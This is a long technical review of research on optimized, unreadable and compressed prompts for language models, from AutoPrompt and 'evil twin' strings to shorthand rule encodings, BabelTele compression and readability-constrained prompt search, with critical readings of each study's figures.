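In *AutoPrompt*, Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) used an automatic search to get facts out of two models that fill in blanks, such as "Dante was born in ___". The models had 110 million and 355 million parameters. The search changed a short string of tokens one position at a time and kept the tokens that made the correct answers more likely. *AutoPrompt* reports that, on a test of factual knowledge, the models gave more correct answers with these strings than with hand-written prompts.

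Rakotonirina, Dessì and colleagues (2023), in *Can discrete information extraction prompts generalize across language models?*, repeated the comparison on 15 models. On average, the searched strings produced the correct answer 32.6% of the time, compared with 22.0% for the hand-written prompts. The hand-written prompts were a weak baseline, since always giving the most common answer to each type of question would have scored 26.9%. The search also used up to 1,000 facts of each type, so some of the strings' advantage may come from information about which answers were common. The hand-written prompts did slightly better with three models, including the two largest versions of GPT-2, which write from left to right as today's chatbots do.

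*RLPrompt* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2022) used reinforcement learning to train a small network to write prompts of two or five tokens. One prompt it found, for rewriting reviews, was "Parameters Comparison )=( Compare either". Most of the tasks involved judging whether a review was positive or negative. With RoBERTa-large, the five-token prompts averaged 75.8% accuracy, compared with 68.6% for hand-written prompts. Strings from the *AutoPrompt* method averaged 56.7% in the same test, so oddness alone did not make a prompt work well.

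None of these models had instruction tuning. In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) call the original aim of replacing hand-written prompts "somewhat obsolete", because newer models respond much better to ordinary language.

### How to find an evil twin

Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2024), in *Prompts have evil twins*, did not try to beat a readable prompt. They looked for an unreadable string with the same effect, which they call an evil twin. Their most successful search works as follows:

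1. Give the model the readable prompt and collect 100 answers.
2. Show GPT-4 the answers, ask it to guess the prompt, and use the guess as the starting string.
3. Try replacing single tokens, and keep the replacement that makes the 100 answers most likely.
4. Repeat the third step many times.

To score a string, Melamed and colleagues compare how likely the answers are after each prompt:

distance = average of [log P(answer | readable prompt) − log P(answer | new string)]

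This estimates the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It is zero only if each possible answer has the same probability under both prompts.

For the request about star formation, the twin's distance was 4.4, and GPT-4's guess, "What leads to the creation of new stars?", had a distance of 16.3. These distances are totals for whole answers, so for a 100-token answer, 4.4 means that each token is about 4% less likely than after the original prompt, and 16.3 means about 15% less likely.

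Rakotonirina and colleagues take this example to mean that models are more likely to provide information about star formation when given the garbled string than when asked the question, but the distance doesn't show that. A model asked the question will probably explain star formation too, though in different words from the original answers, and any difference in words raises the distance. The search also tried many strings and chose among them by distance, while GPT-4 made one guess.

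The original prompt's distance from itself is zero, so a twin could at best tie with it on this measure, and none of the 100 twins did. When the search started from GPT-4's guess, the twins came closer to the original than that guess for 92 of the 100 prompts. When it started from arbitrary tokens, they did so for only 54. The search's success therefore depended heavily on a readable starting point.

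### Moving a string to another model

The search needs access to a model's internal calculations, so a user of a commercial model would have to find a string on an open model and hope that it also works on the commercial one. Melamed and colleagues gave the 100 twins they found on Vicuna-7B to other models and used GPT-4 to judge how well each response answered the original prompt.

| Model | Answered faithfully | Answered partly | Did not answer |
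|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B (used for the search) | 71 | 22 | 7 |
| Gemini Pro | 75 | 8 | 17 |
| GPT-4 | 62 | 7 | 31 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 54 | 8 | 38 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 36 | 5 | 59 |

A string fitted to one small model can work on a different company's system, which is remarkable, but it is a poor way to give instructions. GPT-4 failed to answer 31 of the 100 requests in this form, though they were as simple as naming two ways to aerate soil. The published table has no scores for the readable originals, but these models would surely have answered nearly all of them.

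Older strings transferred even less reliably. Rakotonirina and colleagues (2023) tested strings fitted to BERT-base on other models. The strings gave correct answers 50.1% of the time on BERT-base and 47.0% on the larger BERT, but only 4.7% on the smallest GPT-2, where even hand-written prompts reached 7.2%. Using two models in the search sometimes helped. Strings found using BERT and T5 together averaged 29.5% across all 15 models, compared with 26.9% for strings found using BERT alone, but strings found using T5 and GPT-2 together did worse than those found using either model alone. The strings that transferred best also contained the largest share of real English words.

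It is unclear how model size affects whether these strings transfer between models. Deng and colleagues found that prompts from small models often worked as well or better on larger ones, but prompts from large models did much worse on smaller ones. Melamed and colleagues found the reverse in Pythia, a family of models that differ only in size. The disagreement may arise because Deng and colleagues measured accuracy, while Melamed and colleagues measured distance from an original prompt. An operator can't assume that a string will keep working when the provider replaces the model.

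### What the odd tokens do

Strings found by search are less mysterious than they look, partly because many contain unnecessary tokens. Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues examined 208 ten-token strings that made the model Pythia-6.9B write a particular continuation. They could shorten 73% of the strings without changing the output. The search had to fill exactly ten positions, so some tokens were probably padding.

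The last token was almost never removable, and it usually led naturally into the first word of the output. Some of the other tokens were keywords, which the researchers could replace only with related words, such as "Irish" for "Ireland". The rest were fillers. Those positions had to contain a token, but many unrelated tokens worked equally well.

Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, searched for twins on 17 open models. In the two models whose training text they could check, the twins contained more rare tokens than the readable prompts did. A simple classifier could also tell the two apart from a model's activations, but switching off the features that best separated them generally harmed readable prompts about as much as twins. According to George Washington University's *Intriguing properties of language models*, the activations for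 a twin and its original diverge in the middle layers of instruction-tuned models and become similar again near the end. These results show no sign of a separate mechanism through which odd strings control a model more strongly than words do.

### Unnatural versions of ordinary sentences

Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, searched for strings from which a model can recover the original sentence, whereas an evil twin has to produce the same answers as a prompt. The search starts with the sentence's words in random order and some exclamation marks. It then replaces tokens and keeps the string from which two models, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B, are most likely to reconstruct the sentence.

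One sentence says how many starfish a girl called Carly collected and how many arms they had. Its unnatural version still contains "starfish", "seastar", "arms" and the numbers, but out of order and mixed with pieces of code and words such as "algebra" and "dinner". When Duan and colleagues removed the original words from the search, the strings worked much worse.

The tests used unreadable versions of 100 short statements about invented people and companies, and of 100 easy grade-school mathematics problems. The question about each one was in plain English. The table gives the average accuracy of five models, including GPT-4o, that the search had not used.

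| Form of the text | Invented facts | Grade-school mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 98% | 88% |
| Unreadable string from the search | 80% | 54% |
| Shuffled words and special characters | 54% | 27% |

With the unreadable strings, the models kept 82.0% of their normal accuracy on the invented facts and 61.6% on the mathematics. On the invented facts, the share of wrong answers rose from 2% to 20%, though Duan and colleagues describe this result as on par with natural language.

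The mathematics figure may be too high. Llama 3 8B solved only 58% of the normal problems in this test, so its 50% on the unreadable ones looks like a small loss. In a second test, which put the text and the question in separate messages, it solved 77% of the normal problems and 40% of the unreadable ones. In that test, the five models together kept 88% of their normal accuracy on the facts and 55% on the mathematics.

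In the main test, only one of the 14 comparisons between normal and unreadable text favoured the unreadable version. In that comparison, Mistral-7B scored 93% on the invented facts with the unreadable text and 89% with the normal text. The search had used the same model to select the strings.

The readable question probably helped the model interpret the unreadable text. Duan and colleagues found that a model's internal representations of the normal and unreadable versions became more alike once it processed the question. A question about starfish helps the model identify which of the jumbled words matter. Most requests don't mention the standing rules in a system prompt, so they don't give the model this help with an unreadable rule. Models might therefore lose more accuracy on unreadable rules than on unreadable facts, but Duan and colleagues did not test that.

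### Training on unreadable instructions

Duan and colleagues also trained two versions each of three models on 1,000 pairs of instructions and answers. One version learned from normal instructions and the other from unreadable ones, with the same answers. GPT-4o compared the two versions' responses to ordinary requests. The version trained on unreadable instructions won 49.8% of the comparisons for Llama 3 8B, 47.1% for Gemma 2 9B and 52.2% for Llama 3 70B. The average was 49.71%, and 50% would mean the two versions were equally good.

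Both versions received readable requests in the test, so this result is about training and doesn't show that an unreadable prompt works as well as a readable one. Much of what the models learned may also have come from the readable answers. On a separate set of benchmarks, Gemma scored 60.5% after either kind of training, and 58.2% after training with the instructions left blank. The instructions mattered more for Llama 3 70B, which scored 76.0% after training with normal instructions, 74.8% with unreadable ones and 63.1% with none.

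Training on unreadable text makes models better at reading it. Four models solved an average of 31.8% of new unreadable mathematics problems after training on unreadable ones, compared with 20.6% after training on normal ones. That is still far below what such models achieve on readable problems.

### Where odd text still wins

*Evolving Prompts In-Context* (Wang, Hu and Bing, 2025) provides the best recent evidence that models can use prompts people cannot read. Its method, PromptQuine, takes a prompt containing worked examples and deletes tokens until the text is no longer grammatical, keeping the deletions that raise accuracy. The table gives Llama 3 8B's average accuracy on six tasks, mostly sorting texts by sentiment or topic.

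| Prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| String found by RLPrompt | 67.5% |
| One example per category, unedited | 69.6% |
| Four examples per category, unedited | 72.0% |
| One example per category, with searched readable instructions | 75.8% |
| One example per category, after deletions | 77.5% |
| Four examples per category, after deletions | 81.3% |

Deleting words therefore helped, even compared with readable instructions also found by search, so unreadable prompts sometimes work better. But the strings from RLPrompt, which had beaten hand-written prompts on RoBERTa, now did worse than plain examples. On a review-rewriting task, they scored 4.1, compared with 54.4 for plain examples.

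PromptQuine's gains also depend on the layout of the original prompt. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, its accuracy ranged from 60.8% to 75.1% with small changes to labels and spacing. The method needs a set of test cases with known answers, and it improves a set of examples rather than a rule.

Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Prompts*, tested newer models. They searched mainly for readable system prompts unrelated to the task, such as descriptions of a persona or a ritual. In one experiment they used gibberish instead, with only enough English to specify the answer format. The table gives results on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The first two columns of figures show correct answers, and the last two show how often the model chose option A when the aim was to make it always do so.

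| Model | Correct: best ordinary prompt | Correct: gibberish | Option A: plain order | Option A: gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 36.7% | 29.3% | 51.1% | 63.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 40.0% | 29.3% | 63.3% | 38.2% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 34.4% | 35.6% | 71.1% | 52.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 41.1% | 55.2% | 92.2% | 56.7% |

Batorski and colleagues conclude that gibberish raises accuracy at least as much as their readable but unrelated prompts, but it scored slightly higher only on the two larger models and slightly lower on the two smaller ones. Their comparison with ordinary prompts makes gibberish look better than it was, because they use the same ordinary prompt as the best one for every model, and it was not the best for Llama or OLMo. Compared with the best ordinary prompt for each model, gibberish was clearly better only on Qwen3.5-27B.

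Even that result may be weak evidence of how well the model understood the prompt. The same model scored between 47% and 83% on grade-school mathematics with seven ordinary prompts, all of which give general advice on solving problems. This wide range suggests that some prompts led to answers that were cut off or in the wrong format. A search would favour any prompt that avoids those faults, whatever else it contains. The gibberish was the best of many candidates in a search, whereas the ordinary prompts were not selected that way.

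Choosing option A is closer to following a rule, and the plain instruction to do so worked much better than gibberish on every model except the smallest. Gibberish still had some effect, since models picked A more often than the 25% or so expected from choosing at random among four options. On Qwen3.5-27B, a readable prompt about the importance of being first did best, reaching 99.7% without mentioning option A.

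For more precise rules, direct orders worked much better than unrelated prompts. A direct order to always answer a mathematics problem with a number below 10 worked 78.0% of the time on Qwen3.5-27B, while the best readable but unrelated prompt worked 18.3% of the time. When the answer had to be a prime number, the figures were 65.7% and 15.4%. Qwen3.5-27B was the largest model in the study, and Batorski and colleagues leave larger ones to future work.

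## Compressed and symbolic instructions

People who shorten their prompts by hand mostly do it to save tokens, because providers charge for every token a model receives. They drop small words, abbreviate names and replace phrases with symbols. LLMLingua, a tool published in 2023, does something similar automatically, using a small language model to find and delete tokens that carry little information. *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (Tang, 2026) reports that LLMLingua can shorten prompts to as little as a twentieth of their length with little loss on general tasks. But such tools mainly compress documents and other background material, where a missing word seldom matters, whereas deleting one word from a rule can reverse its meaning.

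### The same rules as sentences, phrases and tags

Tang ran the most direct test of shorthand for rules, with 11 models, 16 programming tasks and more than 830 calls. Each task came with six rules, which Tang wrote in three forms. One form used tags, in which `[Y]` marks a rule about visual styling, `[!Y]` marks a ban on a styling tool, and TW stands for Tailwind, a popular styling library. Anyone given these definitions can read the tags, and many web developers could guess most of them without the definitions.

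| Form | Example | Average length of the rules | Rules followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full sentences | "Use CSS Modules for all styling. Do not use Tailwind CSS" | 428 characters | 97.0% |
| Short phrases | "CSS Modules only, no Tailwind" | 154 characters | 96.3% |
| Tags | `[Y]CSS_MODULES [!Y]NO_TW` | 122 characters | 97.2% |

Writing the rules as tags instead of full sentences made no detectable difference to compliance. The 95% confidence interval for the difference lies within three points of zero. Tang had expected tags to improve compliance by making the rules clearer.

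These figures come from 247 runs of a three-stage process, in which one model wrote a design, another wrote the code and a third audited it. The first model usually turned the tags back into ordinary prose, so the model that wrote the code often had a readable version of the rules. In a smaller test, Tang gave the coding model the design document without the original rules, and Claude Opus still followed 94.4% of the rules, the same as when it had both. The experiment therefore shows that models understand the tags, but is weaker evidence that a coding agent would obey a context file written entirely in tags.

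### Rules that oppose a model's defaults

Compliance depended much more on whether a rule went against the way a model normally writes code. Models followed 99.8% of the rules that fitted their habits and 90.5% of those that didn't. This resembles semantic pressure, the pull toward a forbidden word, except that here the pull is toward a coding habit.

Most of the gap comes from two rules about styling web pages. Models broke them in 36 of 42 runs, usually by putting the styles directly in the code. By Tang's counts, models broke the other rules that opposed their defaults only about 2% of the time. One of the two styling rules was also partly unfair because it required CSS Modules, which keep styles in a separate file, while another rule required all the code in a single file.

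Tang then tested Claude Opus on eight new bans, such as not using Python's standard logging module, running each nine times. Opus obeyed seven of the bans in all 63 runs. It broke the eighth, a ban on the urllib library, every time. It made its network connections another way, as instructed, but still used a small part of urllib to split up web addresses. The results were the same whether the bans were written as sentences, phrases or tags.

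A plain prohibition can therefore work very reliably on a strong model, even in shorthand. The urllib ban may have failed because it covered a helper function that the model didn't associate with the rule's purpose. Tang suggests that models follow instructions about what to use more easily than instructions about what to avoid, but did not test the same rule in both forms. It would be sensible to try a rule that names a replacement for the helper function.

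Tang also reports that models overestimate their own compliance, but Claude Opus's overall estimate was not too high once errors in the checking programs were corrected. When Opus audited the finished code, it judged that 96.3% of the rules had been followed, while the programs gave 95.0%. Where they disagreed, Opus was more lenient 29 times and stricter 11 times. However, the 95.0% matches the programs' results before Tang corrected 26 of their errors. After the corrections, there were 47 failures in 1,482 checks, or 96.8% compliance.

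### How much the tags save

Tang states that tags cut the tokens used for rules by about 71% and the tokens in the whole prompt by 25% to 30%, but the 71% in the published table is a reduction in characters. Short phrases removed 64% of the characters, about nine tenths of that saving, without a key.

The saving on a whole prompt depends on how much of it consists of rules:

total saving ≈ 71% × share of the prompt taken up by rules

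In Tang's tests, the full sentences took up about 36% of the prompt. If an agent's prompt has 4,000 tokens and the rules take up 200, tags save only about 3.5% of the prompt. The percentage saved shrinks as a session adds code and tool results.

Text that looks short can still use many tokens. Tang also wrote the rules in Classical Chinese, a very concise written language, and saved only 4.6%. A common English word is often a single token, but a rare character may take several, so an unusual symbol can use as many tokens as the word it replaces.

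### Mathematical symbols without a key

Tang's tags still contain ordinary words such as "NO" and "React". *Semantic Compression of LLM Instructions via Symbolic Metalanguages* (van Gassen, 2026) goes further and replaces the logic of each instruction with unexplained mathematical symbols. For example, ∈ before "mammal" meant "select mammals", and ¬ before "bird" meant "exclude birds". The table shows how often four of the eight models applied a symbol correctly.

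| Model | ∈ (belongs to) | ∩ (both apply) | ⇒ (if, then) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Chat | 91.3% | 21.4% | no result |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49.9% | 2.7% | 33.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 36.0% | 0.0% | 98.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.0% | 1.5% | 0.0% |

The symbol for combining two conditions failed almost everywhere. According to van Gassen, models often treated the conditions as a list or ignored the negation. A prohibition written with ¬ might therefore fail without warning, or even draw attention to what it was meant to exclude.

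Some of the low scores probably result from how the answers were measured. Kimi K2 answered 100% of the selection tasks correctly with symbols and 90.8% with prose, yet its symbol and prose answers were identical only 8% of the time. With accuracy that high in both sets, most of the differences must have been in details such as formatting. GPT-5.2 also lost points because it wrapped some answers in formatting marks that the checking program couldn't process.

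The reported savings of 62% to 81% are also unreliable, because van Gassen counted pieces of text separated by spaces, and a dense string of symbols can count as one piece but contain many tokens. Still, the large differences between models are a good reason not to replace words like "and" and "not" with symbols. The abbreviated refund rule from the start, "refund ⇒ order# 1st", depends on a symbol that one of these models nearly always applied and another never did.

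### Pseudo-code and JSON

Using symbols only as labels, and keeping the rule itself in words, is less risky. *PromptMN* (Dovdon, 2026) marks parts of a prompt, such as goals, constraints and outputs, with short codes that begin with a percent sign. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Claude models (Opus 4.8 and Fable 5) all interpreted these prompts correctly, including ones with conditions and repeated steps. This shows that the notation is usable, but not that models follow it more often than prose.

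The evidence on JSON is mixed. *PolicyGuard* (2026) tested a filter meant to stop coding agents from leaking sensitive data. The model judged requests 6.1 points more accurately when its policy was in prose than in JSON. With JSON, it wrongly blocked fewer harmless requests (1.3% compared with 3.0%), so its lower accuracy came from allowing more harmful ones.

*PolicyGuard* describes the two policies as having identical content, but it attributes part of the prose version's advantage to the phrase "even if the user frames the request as hypothetical", which it says expresses the intent more richly than a JSON rule. The prose may therefore have worked better partly because it was more complete.

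*Does ISO-Grounded NFR Specification Improve LLM Code Generation?* (2026) found that code passed its tests almost equally often whether the same requirements, such as those for speed and error handling, were written in JSON or prose. The study used one model, and code can pass its tests without meeting every requirement. An older study summarized in *PromptResponse* (2026) compared plain text, markdown, JSON and YAML and found that no format always worked best. Format mattered less for GPT-4 than for GPT-3.5. When Eliav tested recall from long texts, the best layout for one model was sometimes the worst for another.

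### Leaving out the small words

Another popular style is "caveman" English, which drops articles and other small words. *CAVEWOMAN* (Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt, 2026) tested it on eight models with more than 11,000 questions on mathematics, science and general knowledge. A program removed certain types of word from each question but left the system prompt unchanged.

The mildest version, called telegraphic, removed articles, prepositions, conjunctions and words like "must". It lowered accuracy, and with three of the four commercial models it also raised the cost.

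| Model | Change in cost | Change in input tokens | Change in output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | +15.4% | −15.3 | +18.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +5.1% | −15.7 | +12.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +3.1% | −15.7 | +9.9 |
| GPT-4o | −2.6% | −15.3 | +0.1 |

The cost rose because the models wrote longer answers, and output tokens are more expensive than input tokens. Claude Haiku 4.5 cost $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens. Over a million questions, removing 15.7 input tokens from each question saved about $16, but the 9.9 extra output tokens in each answer cost about $50. Asking for terse answers worked much better than writing terse questions, and made three of the four models 1.4 to 2.4 times cheaper.

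The loss of accuracy seems too large to be explained by a few missing words. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 2.7 times as accurate when it had to answer tersely as when it received a terse question. If that ratio compares average accuracy, the model answered at most 37% of the terse questions correctly. The scoring program may have marked some answers wrong because it couldn't extract them. The results labelled GPT-5.4 appear to come from the original GPT-5, judging by the version number in the paper.

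Adeyemi and colleagues did not test standing rules, but their filters could change a rule's meaning. The telegraphic filter would turn "Never reveal another customer's address" into "Never reveal customer's address", which might stop a chatbot from confirming a customer's own address. The next level keeps only nouns, verbs and numbers, so it would remove the prohibition and leave "reveal customer address".

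Chokshi (2026), in *Lexical Prompt Compression for Large Language Models*, avoids the second mistake by protecting words like "not", "no" and "never". His strongest setting removed an average of 40.3% of the tokens from 1,242 prompts, and removing only common small words cut 29.6%. He measured how closely GPT-4o-mini's answers to the compressed prompts resembled its answers to the full ones, not whether they were correct or obeyed a rule. His caveman setting still drops prepositions, so "Ask for the order number before you promise a refund" would lose the word "before", which tells the model which step comes first.

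*Separating Constraint Compliance from Semantic Accuracy* (Baxi, 2025) tested whether models followed an instruction to explain a concept in exactly 35 words, with prompts that ranged from about 2 to 135 words. Compliance was reportedly worst with prompts of about 27 words and good at both extremes. But the paper gives an average score of 6.5 out of 10 for that length in one place and scores between 0.08 and 0.29 out of 1 in another. Its lists of models are also inconsistent, so this result is not a reliable guide to how long a prompt should be.

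### Symbols for facts

Other researchers have used shorthand to store information. In *Telegraph English*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite documents as short lines, using a set of about 40 symbols, such as arrows for causes. The rewritten documents had 41.5% fewer tokens on average. On multiple-choice questions about the main facts, GPT-4.1 scored 99.1% with the rewritten text and 100% with the original.

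The rewriting preserved small details less well. On questions about exact figures and conditions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 99.6% to 96.5%, and GPT-4o mini's from 93.8% to 84.3%. Accuracy was lower still, at 93.3% and 82.0%, when LLMLingua-2, a later version of the deletion tool, shortened the text. In one failure, the rewriting reduced "no later than 30 calendar days after receipt of written notice" to a deadline of "30D" after notice, so the model could no longer tell whether weekends counted.

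Rules tend to depend on details of this kind and are often already short and dense. Arbuzov and colleagues found that some short, dense passages became longer when rewritten. Their format allows at most three symbols in a row, because long chains of symbols in earlier versions confused even GPT-4.

In *Context Compression Is Not One Thing*, Bei, Arbuzov and colleagues (2026) compared a version of this shorthand with prose summaries truncated to the same length. The shorthand scored about 12 points higher on the hardest of three question sets, with no clear difference on the other two. But cutting off the end of each summary put the prose at a disadvantage. Compared with the full text, the shorthand scored 4.8 points higher on one set and 2.3 lower on another.

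### BabelTele, a shorthand for models only

People can still work out most of the text in these formats. In *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language*, Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2026) deliberately gave up human readability. They told a model to compress a document for "another equally intelligent LLM" instead of a human. The model could mix words from any language with emoji and mathematical symbols, but it had to keep every detail and produce text that other models could understand without a key. They call the result BabelTele.

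In one compressed court judgment, π stands for the buyer of a flat, Δ for the people she sued, and a house emoji for the flat. American lawyers use π and Δ for plaintiffs and defendants. Much of the shorthand borrows human conventions, but few people know all of them.

To show how far BabelTele is from normal writing, Zhu and colleagues measured its perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln P(token | earlier text))

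Llama-3-8B's perplexity was 9.6 on the original passages, 11.3 on ordinary summaries and 176.6 on the BabelTele versions. The typical probability it gave to the next token was about 10% for the originals and 0.6% for BabelTele. Compression removes the most predictable words, so some increase in perplexity is unavoidable, and a high value does not show that a text is hard for a model to use.

Zhu and colleagues then compared university students with Gemini 3.1 Pro on 10 passages, each with three multiple-choice questions. The students were less accurate when they worked from BabelTele, and they rated it as more difficult, while Gemini's accuracy remained high. This supports the claim that a text can be much harder for people than for a model.

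However, the test had only 30 questions, and Gemini had written the shorthand itself. The students had no key or practice, so people who used such a format every day might do better. There was also no test without the passages, so we can't tell how many questions Gemini could have answered by guessing or from its training.

### One model's shorthand in another model

In the paper's main result, BabelTele kept 99.5% "semantic fidelity" (accuracy with the compressed text divided by accuracy with the full text) at 27.9% of the original length. That is close to the best case. In a separate test, six models answered 214 questions about passages compressed by each of the six. Across the 36 combinations, fidelity ranged from about 74% to 99.5% and averaged about 88%.

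The table gives the percentage of correct answers in that test.

| Answering model | Full text | Its own shorthand | GPT-5.4's shorthand | Kimi's shorthand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 94.9 | 94.4 | 94.4 | 76.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.4 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 70.6 |
| Gemini | 97.2 | 88.3 | 93.5 | 77.1 |
| DeepSeek | 94.4 | 78.5 | 90.2 | 69.6 |
| Qwen | 94.4 | 74.3 | 92.5 | 70.1 |
| Kimi | 93.0 | 68.7 | 89.3 | 68.7 |

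Accuracy often fell when one model used another's shorthand, but switching models was not the main reason. Gemini, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi all did better with GPT-5.4's shorthand than with their own, which is evidence against each model having a private code.

GPT-5.4's shorthand may have been easier to use because it kept more of the text. On another set of documents, GPT-5.4 removed about 75% of the tokens, while Gemini removed over 95% and the other models between 80% and 90%. But Kimi's shorthand led to more errors than Gemini's even though Kimi removed less, so some models also seem to be worse at writing shorthand. Larger models weren't consistently better at using it. With Gemini's shorthand, a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters lost 10.8 points and one with 397 billion lost 14.0.

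Strong compression often made models reason for longer. DeepSeek used an average of 473 reasoning tokens with the full text, 773 with GPT-5.4's shorthand and 2,493 with Kimi's. If an output token costs five times as much as an input token, the 2,020 tokens added with Kimi's shorthand cancel out a saving of 10,100 input tokens. Summaries and LLMLingua-2 also led to longer reasoning, so the effect isn't specific to unreadable text.

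A readable summary sometimes works nearly as well as unreadable BabelTele text. In a test of an agent's memory of past conversations, Gemini scored 64.8% with the full records, 62.5% with BabelTele and 61.1% with ordinary summaries, which used almost the same number of tokens as BabelTele.

### Recalling a fact and obeying a rule

BabelTele's results show how well models recall content, not whether they obey rules. In the question tests, Zhu and colleagues compressed the documents but left the questions in ordinary language. A clear question tells the model what to look for, as it did with the unreadable strings that Duan and colleagues tested. A standing rule seldom comes with such a question.

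Zhu and colleagues came closest to testing instructions in a research task where two agents exchanged compressed messages. Compression cut token use by 39% to 44% and kept 96.6% to 99.7% of the original score. But the score measured the finished work, so the agents could have ignored an instruction without lowering the score much.

To test whether compression affects how well models follow instructions, researchers would have to write the same system prompt in ordinary language, short phrases and BabelTele, then check each rule separately over many sessions. The prompt would need to include rules that oppose a model's defaults, because the models Tang tested followed nearly all other rules however they were written.

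In at least one special case, a model can follow instructions that people can't read. *Learning a Single Token to Replace Long System Prompts in LLMs* (2025) reports that one learned token can replace a long system prompt and preserve its role, style and task constraints. The token is a set of numbers found by training, so nobody can type it into a prompt.

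## What readable instructions cost and what they protect

An operator who insists on readable instructions gives up some performance if the most effective prompts are gibberish. On a few narrow tasks, the most effective prompts were gibberish, such as those PromptQuine produced by deleting words from existing prompts. But among readable prompts, familiar wording has often worked better than unusual wording.

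### Familiar wording

Small differences in wording can greatly change an older model's accuracy. *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation* (Gonen, Iyer and colleagues, 2022) tested OPT-175B on classifying news articles. Accuracy was 40.9% with the prompt "What is this piece of news regarding?" and 71.2% with "What is the most accurate label for this news article?"

One study tested whether models do better with wording that resembles their training text, using low perplexity as a sign of familiarity. With roughly 100 to 180 wordings for most tasks, lower perplexity usually went with better results. Choosing the three wordings with the lowest perplexity beat hand-written prompts by an average of 1.8 points on OPT and 2.3 on Bloom, both large models of the time. But it worsened OPT's results on three of seven tasks and lowered Bloom's accuracy on one news task by 12.5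 points.

We can't draw conclusions about unreadable prompts from this study, because every wording was ordinary English. In a grammar-judging task, even the highest perplexity among the wordings was only about 26, far below that of BabelTele text.

Later tests weakened the finding. *Monotonic Paraphrasing Improves Generalization of Language Model Prompting* (2024) confirmed it for most tasks but not for news classification, where Gonen and colleagues had found one of their strongest correlations. *FamiCom* (2024) reports that the link is no longer obvious when a task needs more reasoning steps. Cao, Cai and colleagues gave chat models eleven wordings of each request in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (2024). With Llama 2, high perplexity went with better answers about as often as with worse ones. Dong, Zhang and colleagues tested IFEval-style rules in *Revisiting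 the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025), and perplexity predicted success little better than chance on two small Qwen models. An operator therefore can't choose between two readable versions of a rule by comparing their perplexity.

Deliberately rare wording still seems to hurt performance. In *Adam's Law*, Lu, Z.L. and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite mathematics problems with common words and with rare ones, and kept only versions that three people judged to have the same meaning. DeepSeek-V3 solved 71.5% of the problems in common words and 63.6% in rare words, and two other models showed gaps of about eight points. The study compared the most and least common of 20 rewordings, so it doesn't show that simplifying a normal prompt helps, and it didn't test standing rules.

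Dense phrasing may also make models perform worse. Motger, Miaschi and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Performance from Prompt Linguistic Features*, tested 9,000 rewordings of two definitions that small models used to classify software requirements. The models did worse when the definitions had many noun compounds (such as "system quality requirements"), long words, and long lists joined by "and". Similar features make text harder for people to read. The researchers advise against compressing several criteria or exceptions into one sentence.

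The statistical model explained about 42% of the variation in the scores, but that figure may be too high because all the rewordings came from 100 original pairs of definitions, and the test data could contain rewordings of the same pairs as the training data. The long words were also mostly names of software qualities, such as "maintainability", so the content of those definitions, rather than their long words, might have caused the problem.

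### Why a search for effect alone finds gibberish

Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026), in *BayesPrompt*, explain why automatic searches produce unreadable prompts. Suppose a program looks for a question q that makes a model give a certain answer a. The usual search minimizes

−log P(a | q)

This score depends only on how likely a string makes the answer, so it doesn't favour readable strings. Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, which allows roughly 10^51 strings of ten tokens. Only a tiny fraction of these are sentences, and many different strings can make the answer likely.

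The remedy is to add a prior, which here is the probability that the model would write the question in the first place:

−log P(a | q) − log P(q)

By Bayes' rule, the question with the lowest total is the most probable one given the answer. Two invented prompts show how the second term changes the choice:

| Prompt | P(a given q) | P(q) | Effect only | Effect and prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | 0.9 | 10^−50 | 0.1 | 115.2 |
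| Plain question | 0.5 | 10^−15 | 0.7 | 35.2 |

Gibberish has the lower score when only the effect counts, but the plain question wins easily with the prior.

The prior alone was not enough to make prompts readable. One rival method swapped tokens to improve the combined score, but it still produced mostly gibberish when it started from random tokens. BayesPrompt starts from a readable draft written by a second model, which was trained to generate questions from their answers. It then proposes small replacements, insertions and deletions, and accepts each at random, with a higher probability if the change improves the combined score. When the token-swapping method started from the same kind of draft, its results came close to BayesPrompt's.

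The test used 371 answers and a model with one billion parameters. For 329 of them, a judge model picked BayesPrompt's question as the most plausible of four. However, the judge was instructed to consider naturalness, so it was unlikely to pick the gibberish.

Readability made the questions less effective. The intended answer was slightly less likely after BayesPrompt's questions than after the original ones, but much more likely after questions from an unrestricted search. Some of the readable questions also made little sense. When the intended answer named the two sides in the First World War, BayesPrompt wrote "was the and fought in ww1 together too?", and the model replied "France". Nando Tezoh and colleagues did not test rules, which usually allow many acceptable answers instead of one target.

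### Optimisers that write ordinary language

Other programs never leave ordinary language. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe one that improves a prompt as follows:

1. Run the current prompt on a few tasks and record the model's reasoning, its output and any feedback, such as an error message.
2. Give the record to a language model and ask it to revise the prompt.
3. Run the new prompt on the same tasks, and keep it only if the score rises.
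4. Choose the next prompt to revise from all those that did best on at least one task.

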